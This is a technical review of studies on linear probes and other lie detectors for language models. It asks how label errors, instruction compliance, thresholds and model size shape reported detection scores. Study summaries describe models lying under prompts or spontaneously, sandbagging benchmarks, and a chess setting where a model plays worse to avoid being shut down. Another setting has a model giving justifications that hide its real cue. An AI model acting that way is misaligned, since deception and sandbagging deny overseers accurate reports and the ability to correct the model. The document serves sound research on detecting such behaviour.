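The paper reports that 66.5% and 79.2% of responses were "classified as deceptive", but doesn't identify the responses or the classifier. These figures are more likely to be shares of the arguments for wrong options than of all the arguments. About half of all the arguments defended the right option, so a classifier that labeled 79.2% of all the arguments deceptive would have mislabeled many honest ones.

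It is also unclear which of two classifiers produced the percentages. One is the checker, which tested whether the argument supported the assigned option, whether it mentioned any other option, and whether its language was persuasive and formal. The other is the baseline that the probes were compared with, in which GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini classified arguments as deceptive or not. If the percentages come from the checker, some of the failures may be arguments for the wrong option that also mentioned the right one, and these would still be correctly labeled "deceptive". If they come from the baseline, some of the failures may be deceptive arguments that it missed. Either way, the true share of wrong labels is probably lower than the third and the fifth that the percentages suggest.

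Boxo and colleagues also seem to have used filtered data for their probes, since they list filtering the arguments as a step after generating them and before collecting activations and training the classifier for each model. They say they added the filter because the models differed so much in how well they followed instructions. They don't report how many arguments it removed or how often the checker was wrong.

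#### How much the labels could explain

If the filter did nothing, all the failures were wrong labels and the honest class was clean, a perfect detector would score 0.83 on the 1.5B model and 0.90 on the 14B. The actual gap between the probes was 20–30 percentage points, far more than this difference of six.

For a realistic probe the difference is smaller still. If the 14B probe measured 0.80, its true accuracy would be about 0.88, and an equally good probe on the 1.5B model would have measured 0.75. The real one measured about 0.50. Wrong test labels would therefore explain about five of the 30 points. When the smaller model's probe is at chance, the share of the gap that they explain depends only on the two compliance rates:

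1 − 0.665/0.792 ≈ 0.16

So even on these pessimistic assumptions, wrong test labels account for about a sixth of the gap.

Wrong training labels could also widen the gap a little. If random errors multiply a dataset's effective size by d², 400 labels would be equivalent to about 180 clean ones for the 1.5B model and 250 for the 14B. That might lower the smaller model's probe score by a few points, but it seems very unlikely to make a good probe useless.

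Wu and Wei found that probes on small models can need thousands of labels, so a shortage of labels could make these probes fail even if every label were right. If Boxo and colleagues trained on only a few hundred arguments per model, their 1.5B probes may have failed for lack of data. They could have tested this by training the probes on different numbers of arguments and checking whether accuracy was still rising at the largest number.

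#### What the 1.5B model knew

Each prompt in this study is a request for a persuasive argument for a named option, with permission to put persuasiveness before factual accuracy. The prompts for right and wrong options differ only in the option named. None contains an instruction to lie, so a probe can't separate the classes by detecting one.

Instead, the probe has to pick up some sign that the option is wrong. If that sign is the model's belief about the answer, the probe can only be as accurate as the model. On a question where the model wrongly believes option A, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would label an argument for A honest, which is an error according to the answer key. Each model's accuracy on the two-option questions would be a ceiling on the accuracy of this kind of probe, but the paper doesn't report it.

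The labels have the same weakness, because the filter doesn't check whether the model believes the option it defends. Mistaken beliefs should be more common in the 1.5B model, and they may explain more of its poor result than its failures to follow instructions do. But they are unlikely to explain all of it unless the model was close to guessing on the questions.

Probe scores also differed between models of the same size. The probe on DeepSeek's 7B model scored at least ten points higher than the one on the ordinary Qwen 7B model. Better compliance could explain some of that difference if the filter let many wrong labels through, but there is no way to tell how much without a compliance figure for each model.

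Boxo and colleagues also counted how many separate directions in the activations carried information about deception. They trained a probe, removed the direction it had used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. They suspect that more capable models will have even more.

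These counts are harder to compare across model sizes than accuracy is. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so there are more directions to find. Wrong labels also make weak directions harder to detect, so the process would end sooner on a model with poor labels.

### Twelve models from 0.5B to 176B

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) cover a much wider range of sizes in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, they found that AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.81. If 5% means five points on the AUROC scale, the total rise over the whole range is about 13 points.

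Differences in compliance alone could produce a slope like this. Going by Boxo and colleagues' two percentages, compliance rises by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. If a probe's true AUROC were 0.95 on every model, this would raise its measured AUROC by about six points per tenfold increase. If the trend held across the full range, compliance would be about 60% at 0.5B and 94% at 176B, which is plausible.

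The calculation applies only if each model wrote its own responses and the labels came from the prompts, with no check on what the model did. If all 12 models read the same transcripts with the same labels, compliance can't have affected the slope. The slope would look the same in either case. Until the labelling for each model is known, the slope is therefore weak evidence that detection improves with model size.

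Another result in the same paper is easier to interpret because it compares probes on the same data. Combining probes from several layers improved AUROC by 29% on Insider Trading and by 78% on Harm-Pressure Knowledge, two parts of a collection of lie-detection tests called Liars' Bench. Nordby and colleagues list scores of 0.953 and 0.91 on these two parts. If the improvements are relative and led to those scores, the single-layer probes scored about 0.74 and 0.51.

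Bad labels can't explain the single-layer probe's 0.51. The combined probe reached 0.91 on the same test, so no more than about 9% of the labels could be wrong on average, unless that probe was responding to something other than lying. Nordby and colleagues found that the best layer varies between models and tasks, so probing the same relative layer in every model could also produce a misleading trend.

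*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a smaller rise. Its lie detector had an AUROC of 0.981 on a 1B model, 0.989 at 3B, 0.993 at 8B and 0.995 at 70B. The paper says this fits the intuition that larger models represent deception more clearly. Measured as 1 − AUROC, the probe's error fell substantially, from 0.019 to 0.005.

A detector that was perfect on all four models would still show the trend if just 3.8% of the deceptive labels were wrong for the 1B model and 1% for the 70B. The error rates could differ in this way if the labels depended on what each model did. If every model read the same responses, the label errors would be the same for all of them and could not explain the improvement.

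### Near-perfect probes on Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1B to 27B. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model either to answer factual questions honestly or to give intentionally false answers, and the label came from the prompt. A second dataset used role-play to induce deception. A third came from the MASK benchmark and contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Kumar left sandbagging out of the main experiment because the models complied too rarely.

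On the main dataset, the probes scored at least 0.998 on every model. But between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled "deceptive" may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. If those labels were wrong and all the "honest" labels were right, a perfect lie detector would have scored only 0.80–0.86.

The probes scored well above that limit, so they must have detected something other than false answers. Some of the correct answers could be failed attempts to lie, but a model trying to answer falsely would rarely get a third of the questions right. More likely, the probes detected the prompt. Kumar similarly concludes that these probes are better at detecting a deceptive prompt than at telling whether the model deceived anyone.

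Poor compliance didn't create a false trend in this study. The probes didn't depend on what the model did, so poor compliance couldn't lower their scores. The flat scores across the four sizes are therefore very weak evidence about whether lies are equally easy to detect in all of them.

Differences between the sizes appeared when Kumar made the task harder. In one test, Kumar reduced the activations to a few principal components, the directions along which they vary most, before training the probe. In another, Kumar tested the full probe on eight unusual styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and slang. The table gives the AUROC for each size. The style tests with retrained probes covered only the 4B and 27B models.

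| Test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probe, ordinary style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| One component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| Three components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| Five components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| Full probe, eight unusual styles | | 0.759 | | 0.485 |
| Probe retrained on four of the styles, tested on the other four | | 0.979 | | 0.983 |

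With one component, a study that stopped at 12B would have found steady improvement with model size. With three components, the 4B model did best and the 27B did about as well as the 1B. All these probes were tested on the same models and kind of data, so the apparent effect of size depends heavily on probe design.

In the style tests, the usual trend reverses and the larger model's probe falls to chance. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data. The original probe was trained on only one style, and adding four more almost completely restored its performance on styles outside its training data.

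Wrong test labels can't explain the fall. To do so, they would have to be so inaccurate that the 27B model was no more likely to lie under the "lie" prompt than under the honest prompt. In that case, retraining a probe that detects lying wouldn't have helped, but retraining did help. If the probe instead detects which prompt the model was given, its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the model complies.

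It is less clear what the retrained probe learned. Its training examples still came from prompts to lie or be honest, now in several styles. It may have become better at recognising lies, or just at recognising the instruction in any style. Testing it only on responses to the "lie" prompt would help show which, since the models told the truth often enough despite being told to lie that the test would include both lies and true responses.

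Kumar also found that probes trained on one dataset did badly on another. Reading a different layer still left gaps of 0.336 AUROC for the 12B model and 0.425 for the 27B. Kumar attributes this to the models representing different kinds of deception along different directions.

Another possible reason is that the two datasets define their labels differently. Labels in the main dataset come from the prompt, while those in the MASK data depend on whether the answer contradicts the model's belief. If a probe has learned to detect an explicit instruction to lie, the MASK data may contain nothing similar for it to detect. The probe would then transfer badly even if every label were correct by its own dataset's definition.

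### Scores below chance

The transfer problem is more extreme in a set of tests on small models. These tests reuse data from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which studied Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-play scenarios. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), the instruction-based probe scored above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging.

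The blog post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* ran the 70B model's responses from this work through five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained new probes on the smaller models' activations. Probes trained on the role-play responses scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on the sandbagging responses, consistently ranking deceptive responses below honest ones.

The small models' failures to follow instructions can't have caused these scores, because those models didn't write the responses. They all processed the same text with the same labels. Ordinary label errors couldn't produce such low scores anyway, because about 88% of the labels in each class would have to be wrong to turn a true AUROC of 0.95 into 0.157.

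The choice of tokens strongly affected the scores. The original probes averaged activations over the whole response. In a follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B, the same author trained a second probe on only the last four tokens and tested both on 912 sandbagging responses. The whole-response probe scored 0.221, and the four-token probe scored 0.577, slightly better than chance.

The author then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. This raised the whole-response score to 0.428 but lowered the four-token score to 0.385. The original wording, length or reasoning must therefore have contributed to the reversed ranking, although the experiment couldn't determine which. Removing only the formatting tags had made little difference in earlier tests.

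Another weakness of the sandbagging data is that the labels are closely tied to where the questions came from. The questions have more than one source, including MMLU and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the author found that source alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. Only 21 of the deceptive responses were to MMLU questions, and only 29 of the honest ones were to WMDP questions.

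A probe that responds to the topic could therefore score very high or very low on this dataset without detecting deception. If training on role-play happened to make it score text about dangerous science lower, it would rank most of the deceptive responses at the bottom. The author doesn't know whether the probes relied on topic, but the effect of the fixed sentence appeared within each question source, so topic alone can't explain it.

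Larger models can also show reversed scores, so the small size of the models does not fully explain them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested several existing probes on models that were playing a persona. One scored 0.982 on Gemma 3 27B when the model wrote its own replies, but 0.201 when the researchers supplied the persona's reply. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 1.000 to 0.171 under the same change. Another probe stayed above 0.93 on both models, so the reversal depended on how each probe had been trained.

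## Lie detectors and monitors compared across models

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models. The Spearman correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and a model's Intelligence Index score ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. But the team labelled each response by its prompt, so more capable models' better compliance with the prompts could account for some of the trend.

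### Four detectors on 31 models

The test uses trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answers each question once under a system prompt that encourages honesty and once under a prompt that encourages lying. There are 64 prompts of each kind. Some of the lying prompts give a direct order, while others use role-play or pressure. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

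Two of the detectors are probes. The Apollo probe follows the design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* and learns from a model's activations as the model reads the beginnings of factual statements under honest or deceptive system prompts. The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. The third detector classifies the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the response. Cooney and colleagues trained these three detectors separately for each model.

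The fourth detector is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. It gives a rating from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.

The table gives the balanced accuracy for nine of the models.

| Model | Index | Apollo probe | DYL probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
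| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.74 | | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Recalculating the correlations from the full set of scores gives about 0.41 for the unrelated questions, 0.52 for the Apollo probe, 0.54 for DYL and 0.71 for the judge.

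These trends leave a lot of variation unexplained. Qwen3 14B and 32B have the same index score, but the Apollo probe did much better on the 14B model. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index score of all 31 models, yet the Apollo probe did no better on it than on Llama 3.3 70B, which is near the bottom.

### What the knowledge filter leaves in

Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This removes most of the errors that come from ignorance, but not the cases where the model knows the answer and gives it despite being told to lie. They describe no check that the responses to lying prompts were false, and they acknowledge that some lie labels may be wrong.

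Role-play prompts may also change what the model believes, so Cooney and colleagues recommend the dataset mainly for comparing detectors with each other. The filter gives each model its own set of questions, and a weak model's questions are probably more often about well-known facts.

The judge's scores put a rough limit on the number of wrong labels. Even a perfect lie detector can't exceed a balanced accuracy of 1 − (α + β)/2. The judge scored 0.85 on Qwen3 4B, so α + β can't be more than 0.30 for that model. Correcting for that many errors would raise the Apollo probe's score from 0.64 to 0.70, still far below its 0.95 on Qwen3.5 27B. Wrong test labels therefore explain at most about six of the 31 points between the two models.

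The same method gives a rough estimate of how much of the whole trend wrong labels could explain. If wrong labels caused every point the judge lost on the 28 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, correcting the Apollo probe's scores accordingly would lower their correlation with the index from about 0.45 to 0.34. Some of the trend remains even under this extreme assumption, but with only 28 models, a correlation of 0.34 could be due to chance.

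These limits hold only if the judge is detecting lies. The judge isn't given the system prompt, but a model's reasoning may mention it, so the judge could be responding to the instruction rather than to a lie. If a model writes that it will lie and then answers correctly, the judge might still count the response as a lie, and the label would agree with the judge even though the answer was true.

The Apollo probe may also be detecting the instruction. Its training examples differ in the system prompt, and their text is prewritten, so it doesn't depend on whether the model would lie. If the probe learned to detect prompts that ask for deception, the model's poor compliance wouldn't lower the probe's score.

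Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B a system prompt that told it the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing. They then asked it about the user's gender, where it should lie, and about things it didn't know, such as the user's age. The system prompt was the same for both kinds of question, so detecting the prompt couldn't help distinguish lies from honest answers. The balanced accuracy of the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector fell to about 0.5, and their AUROC was 0.65–0.70. DYL still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

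Cooney and colleagues conclude that the two weaker detectors don't generalise to this kind of behaviour. Detectors that do respond to lying could also fail to generalise to it, since denying knowledge is different from giving a wrong trivia answer. DYL's success is not conclusive either, because the lies were all about gender and the honest answers were about other topics.

Wrong labels can also affect the training of some detectors. The Apollo probe trains on the same text for every model, but DYL and the unrelated-questions classifier learn from answers that each model wrote under honest and lying prompts. The team again filtered for knowledge, and for DYL they also removed honest answers that the model later called lies. But they describe no check for true answers to lying prompts. If weak models gave more of these, their detectors had worse training data.

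### Why the judge fails on Llama 3.3 70B

If the judge raised no false alarms, its balanced accuracy of 0.53 means that it caught only 6% of Llama's lies.

The most likely reason is missing evidence. Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, so with the system prompt removed, the judge receives only a trivia question and a wrong answer, which could be a lie or a mistake. Under the judge's instructions, a mistake doesn't count as a lie. A reasoning model's transcript can show which it was, because the model may write down the right answer before it gives a different one. Cooney and colleagues didn't ask the models to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

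The pattern across models supports this explanation. The judge's four lowest scores, all between 0.52 and 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and the two Gemma 3 models, none of which is a reasoning model. The judge scored 0.94 on Gemma 4 E2B, a very small reasoning model whose index score is only one point above Llama's.

Wrong labels could in principle produce the same result, since a perfect judge would have scored 0.53 if Llama had lied on only 6% of the lying prompts. But the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions both scored 0.84 on Llama. If they were detecting lies, α + β was at most 0.32, and correcting for that much label error would raise the judge's score only to 0.54.

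If they were detecting the prompt instead, this argument fails, but Kumar's results for Gemma 3 are still evidence that wrong labels weren't the main cause. In Kumar's main dataset, the Gemma 3 models gave false answers to at least 59% of the prompts that told them to. At that rate, a perfect judge would score about 0.80, well above the 0.59 and 0.60 that GPT-5.5 Pro scored on the two Gemma 3 models. The two studies used different lying prompts, so their compliance rates may also differ.

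The cut-off of 8 may also have lowered the judge's score. A rating of 6 or 7 means "quite likely lying" but doesn't count as a detection. If the judge gave such ratings to many of Llama's wrong answers, a lower cut-off would have caught more lies. Researchers could measure the effect of missing evidence directly by deleting the reasoning from a reasoning model's transcripts and running the judge again. The labels would stay the same, so any drop in the score would come from the lost evidence.

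Some of the judge's improvement with capability comes from comparing models that show their reasoning with models that don't. Without Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models, the judge's correlation with the index falls from 0.71 to about 0.61. The remaining trend may reflect better compliance, clearer reasoning or both.

MiniMax-M2 is the clearest exception among the reasoning models. The judge and both probes scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on it. Three such different detectors could agree by coincidence, but wrong labels would also produce similar scores by limiting all three equally. If the model told the truth on half of the lying prompts, no lie detector could score above 0.75. On Gemma 4 31B, by contrast, DYL scored only 0.68 while the other three detectors scored at least 0.94, so the problem is probably DYL or its threshold.

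### Lie detectors in preference learning

Researchers can also use a lie detector during training to make a model more honest. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

Preference learning trains a model on judgments of which of two responses is better. A cheap reviewer may prefer a convincing lie to the truth, which teaches the model to lie. In the FAR.AI method, a linear probe flags suspicious responses, and a more reliable but expensive reviewer judges those. FAR.AI simulated both reviewers, which preferred a lie to the truthful response about 73% of the time when the probe missed the lie and about 12% of the time when the probe flagged it.

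They then measured undetected deception, the share of the trained model's responses that were deceptive and that the probe didn't flag. When the probe's threshold during training caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B one. The trend was weaker at thresholds that caught fewer lies.

This is good news for the method, but it doesn't show that lies are easier to detect in larger models, because undetected deception depends on how often a model deceives as well as how often the probe misses it. Before any of this training, the smallest models gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that models that were more deceptive before the reinforcement learning stage tended to have more undetected deception after it. They say this helps explain why the larger models did better.

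#### Labels for the probe and labels for the results

The team used two kinds of label. They trained the main probe on DolusChat, a dataset in which each question has a truthful and a deceptive response, written in advance by people or by other models. These labels are text-fixed, so compliance can't affect them. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model and tended to rise with model size, most clearly for Llama. This rise is better evidence of a real improvement than the fall in undetected deception, although scores above 0.98 leave little room to improve.

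DolusChat comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. If that study also tested its detector on the ready-made responses, compliance can't explain the small rise it reported either.

The undetected deception figures instead use behaviour labels. GPT-4o compared each trained model's response with the facts in its prompt and classified it as truthful, deceptive or ambiguous. GPT-4o's instructions define a deceptive response as one that tries to make the reader believe something the context doesn't support. A response containing a detail the model invented by mistake can easily fit that definition, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the smaller models tended to make things up.

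In one example, the 1B model received a prompt in which a wellness programme had reduced staff stress by only 15%. The model wrote that the programme "hasn't achieved the desired 15% reduction". The judge labelled this deceptive, but it looks more like a misreading, and the probe gave it a deception score of 0.071. Such mistakes count as undetected deception, so if small models make more of them, some of the fall from 34% to 14% comes from better reading comprehension rather than greater honesty.

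The team's check on the judge doesn't settle how common this is, because the 50 responses it used came from DolusChat rather than from the trained models. GPT-4o agreed with a person on 86% of them. The judge's labels also depend on how its instructions are worded. For one trained 8B model, the share of responses labelled deceptive was 57.5% with an older version of the instructions and 74% with the final version. A person who reviewed the disagreements usually sided with the final version. The two versions mostly agreed on the smallest and largest untrained models, but both may produce the same mistake about invented details.

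#### Lies without an instruction

In a separate test, the team had Llama 8B and 70B write their own truthful and deceptive responses. The models were asked to deceive in most of the deceptive cases, but in some they did so without being asked. GPT-4o mini checked the responses, so the labels didn't depend on the instructions alone.

The probes separated prompted lies from truthful responses almost perfectly but did poorly on spontaneous lies. At the team's threshold, the probes flagged 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. A probe trained on each model's own responses ranked a spontaneous lie above the truthful response to the same question 61% of the time for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B. For a probe trained on DolusChat, these figures were 54% and 53%.

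The spontaneous lies were also subtler. Many misled by omission or careful wording, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. The labels may therefore be less reliable here, and the probes' task is harder. Still, a high score on prompted lies is weak evidence of how well a probe will detect spontaneous ones, and a larger model doesn't necessarily help.

### Lies under pressure in twelve settings

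Earlier studies, including Liars' Bench, found that detectors trained on one kind of lie often fail on others. This may be because researchers trained them on off-policy lies, meaning lies the tested model didn't produce itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme.

They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings designed to make the models lie. In one setting, a model playing chess is told in the system prompt that it will be permanently shut down if it plays too well, and it then chooses a worse move. In another, the model sees examples in which a star marks the right answer. It then follows a star to a wrong answer and gives a justification that doesn't mention the star.

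For each example, the team asked the question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case using the ground truth. These labels depend on what the model did, so a model that tells the truth under pressure doesn't count as lying. They have a different weakness, because an unsure model may change its answer at random. Weak models are probably unsure more often, so the labels may have contained more false "lies" from them before the review. The review changed about 25% of the labels.

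The team used each model as its own lie detector, showing it the conversation and asking whether it, or "the assistant", had lied. Without further training, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models were near chance. Models did better when asked about an assistant's lie than about their own.

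This improvement with size is hard to interpret because the model that lies and the model that judges the lie both change. A larger model may tell lies that are easier to spot, or it may be better at spotting them. Using one judge for all the models' transcripts would help separate these explanations. The mix of lies can also vary between models, since some lied far more often than others. GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7% of cases, GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%, and Qwen3-235B in 20.1%.

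Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question about lying. The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than without training. Using a model's own lies therefore wasn't enough to make a detector generalise, and off-policy data can't fully explain the earlier failures.

The result doesn't rule out off-policy data as one cause, because the team trained models to give a one-word verdict and didn't test probes. A mismatch between the responses a probe is trained on and those it is used on can hurt it badly. When FAR.AI trained a probe on ready-made responses and used it on Llama 8B's own, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones at thresholds meant to catch nearly all lies.

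Wrong labels may also have contributed. Random errors would have lowered the scores on familiar kinds of lie too, and a score of 0.95 allows for few of them. But a detector can learn errors that follow a pattern. If the labels in one setting treat every change of answer as a lie, a detector can score well there by spotting changes of answer and then fail elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues suspect this happened with sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

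### Where the threshold goes

Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for their three trained detectors so that each would flag 1% of ordinary responses to prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The trivia answers are a different kind of text, so the same threshold may flag far more or far fewer than 1% of the honest ones, and the difference can vary from model to model.

Even a small change in the calculation can affect a probe's measured performance. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code.

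The probe scores every token and averages those scores to score the response. The threshold should therefore be the 99th percentile of the response averages, but the code pooled the token scores from all the responses and took the 99th percentile of those. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Response length is one possible explanation. Suppose the calibration set has 98 low-scoring responses of 200 tokens each and two high-scoring responses of five tokens each. The short responses contain only ten of the 19,610 tokens, so they hardly affect the pooled percentile. But they make up 2% of the responses, so a threshold that flags only 1% of responses has to be much higher.

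The probe and the labels were the same before and after the correction. By the recall formula, wrong labels would cause an equally large drop only if about a quarter of the deceptive class were really honest. A cross-model study that reports recall, or balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, can therefore show large differences unrelated to compliance or probe quality.

Even with a high AUROC, a probe's detection rate can depend heavily on the false-alarm rate allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

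Researchers can instead fix the recall and let the false alarms vary, as the FAR.AI team did. At a recall of 90%, the gap in false alarms between Llama and Qwen depended heavily on the probe's training data. The probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on the MASK data flagged 3.7% for Llama, but Hollinsworth and colleagues report 43–67% for Qwen.

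The low scores in the 31-model comparison may have the same cause. The Apollo probe's 0.64 on Qwen3 4B, for example, could come from a badly placed threshold rather than a weak signal. The per-model results include only balanced accuracy, not the AUROC needed to distinguish between these explanations.

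## Probe studies whose labels are fixed by the text

In studies whose labels are fixed by the text, the model only reads a sentence and has no instruction to follow, so poor instruction-following can't create a false trend across model sizes.

The labels may still be wrong, but they are equally wrong for every model. These errors therefore don't change whether a line is flat or falling, though they make a falling line less steep on a logarithmic scale.

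### Six tasks and twenty models

Wu and Wei ran the largest study of this kind. They probed 20 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. Seven are Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The others come from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. For each model and task, they trained probes at ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and tested them on a fixed set of 36,000 examples.

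All six datasets consist of pairs like the two sentences about Bruce Darnell. The last column of the table shows how the probe error of the Qwen 2.5 models changes each time model size doubles.

| Task | What differs within a pair | Source of the label | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | Lookup in a table of facts | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | The user's claim, which the assistant accepts | The same lookup | 0.75 |
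| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with the content | Human votes, listed categories, AI judges | 0.89 |
| General harm | A few words of a request | Claude wrote a harmful request and a harmless twin | 0.75 |
| Jailbreak | The request inside a jailbreak prompt | As for general harm | 0.87 |
| Prompt injection | The request inside data that an agent reads | As for general harm | 0.88 |

Pairing makes it harder for a probe to score well on vocabulary alone. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that used only the presence of words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. Some textual clues remain even in the pairs. In the truth test set, a simple text classifier reached 0.85 on statements about given names, where the true answer often resembles the person's full name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi."

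Wu and Wei compared their last-token probe with one called CC++, which reads every layer at every token and has almost 30 times as many weights on a 7B model.

### How the error falls with size

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the truth task fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen 2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B. Wu and Wei fitted a power law to the seven models:

E(N) = A × N^(−s)

The fitted equation is E = A·N^(−s), where E is the probe error and N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit gave A = 0.15, which is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and s = 0.22, so each doubling of size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Every model's error was within 0.012 of the fitted value.

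The other families follow the same kind of curve on this task, but at different rates. Doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral 3. Both probes improved with size in all 30 combinations of the six tasks and five families.

The slope is much less reliable when it is fitted over a narrow range of model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring Qwen 2.5 sizes at a time, the slope s ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so for one pair the larger model had the higher error. The slope became stable only when the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. A study of two or three similar model sizes can therefore easily miss a real trend or exaggerate one.

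Scaling laws fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models predicted the error of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with only 23% when assuming no change from the 3B model.

Larger models usually have more layers for CC++ to read. Wu and Wei controlled for this with three pairs of models that differ in size but have the same number of layers. The average drop in error across the six tasks matched the law's prediction from parameter count, so the extra layers don't explain the trend.

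Parameter count isn't the whole explanation either. Wu and Wei also probed OLMo 3 7B during its training. The last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.111 in the released model. The parameter count stayed the same, so the improvement must come from what the model learned.

Chat models seem to follow the same trend as base models. The chat versions of Qwen 2.5 had lower error than the base versions at all seven sizes, and their error fell slightly faster with size. Wu and Wei tested this only with the last-token probe on the truth task.

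*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives a little more support. It used directions in the activations to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge rose from 61.1% for a 1.5B Qwen model to 80.0% for a 7B one. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the method improved on the models' ordinary answers by about 42 percentage points at both sizes.

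### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei's second law describes how the error falls as a probe gets more labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels and B is a constant, about 3,400 for CC++ on the truth task with Qwen 2.5. With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, or chance level. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error the probe can reach on that model. Because D is multiplied by √N, a model with four times as many parameters needs half as many labels to bring the fraction down to the same value.

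Fitting each model separately gave the halfway points mentioned earlier, 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B. The number didn't fall steadily with size, since the 3B model needed 975 labels and the 7B model 2,132. The law uses one value of B for all sizes, which smooths out such differences. Its predictions were off by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst.

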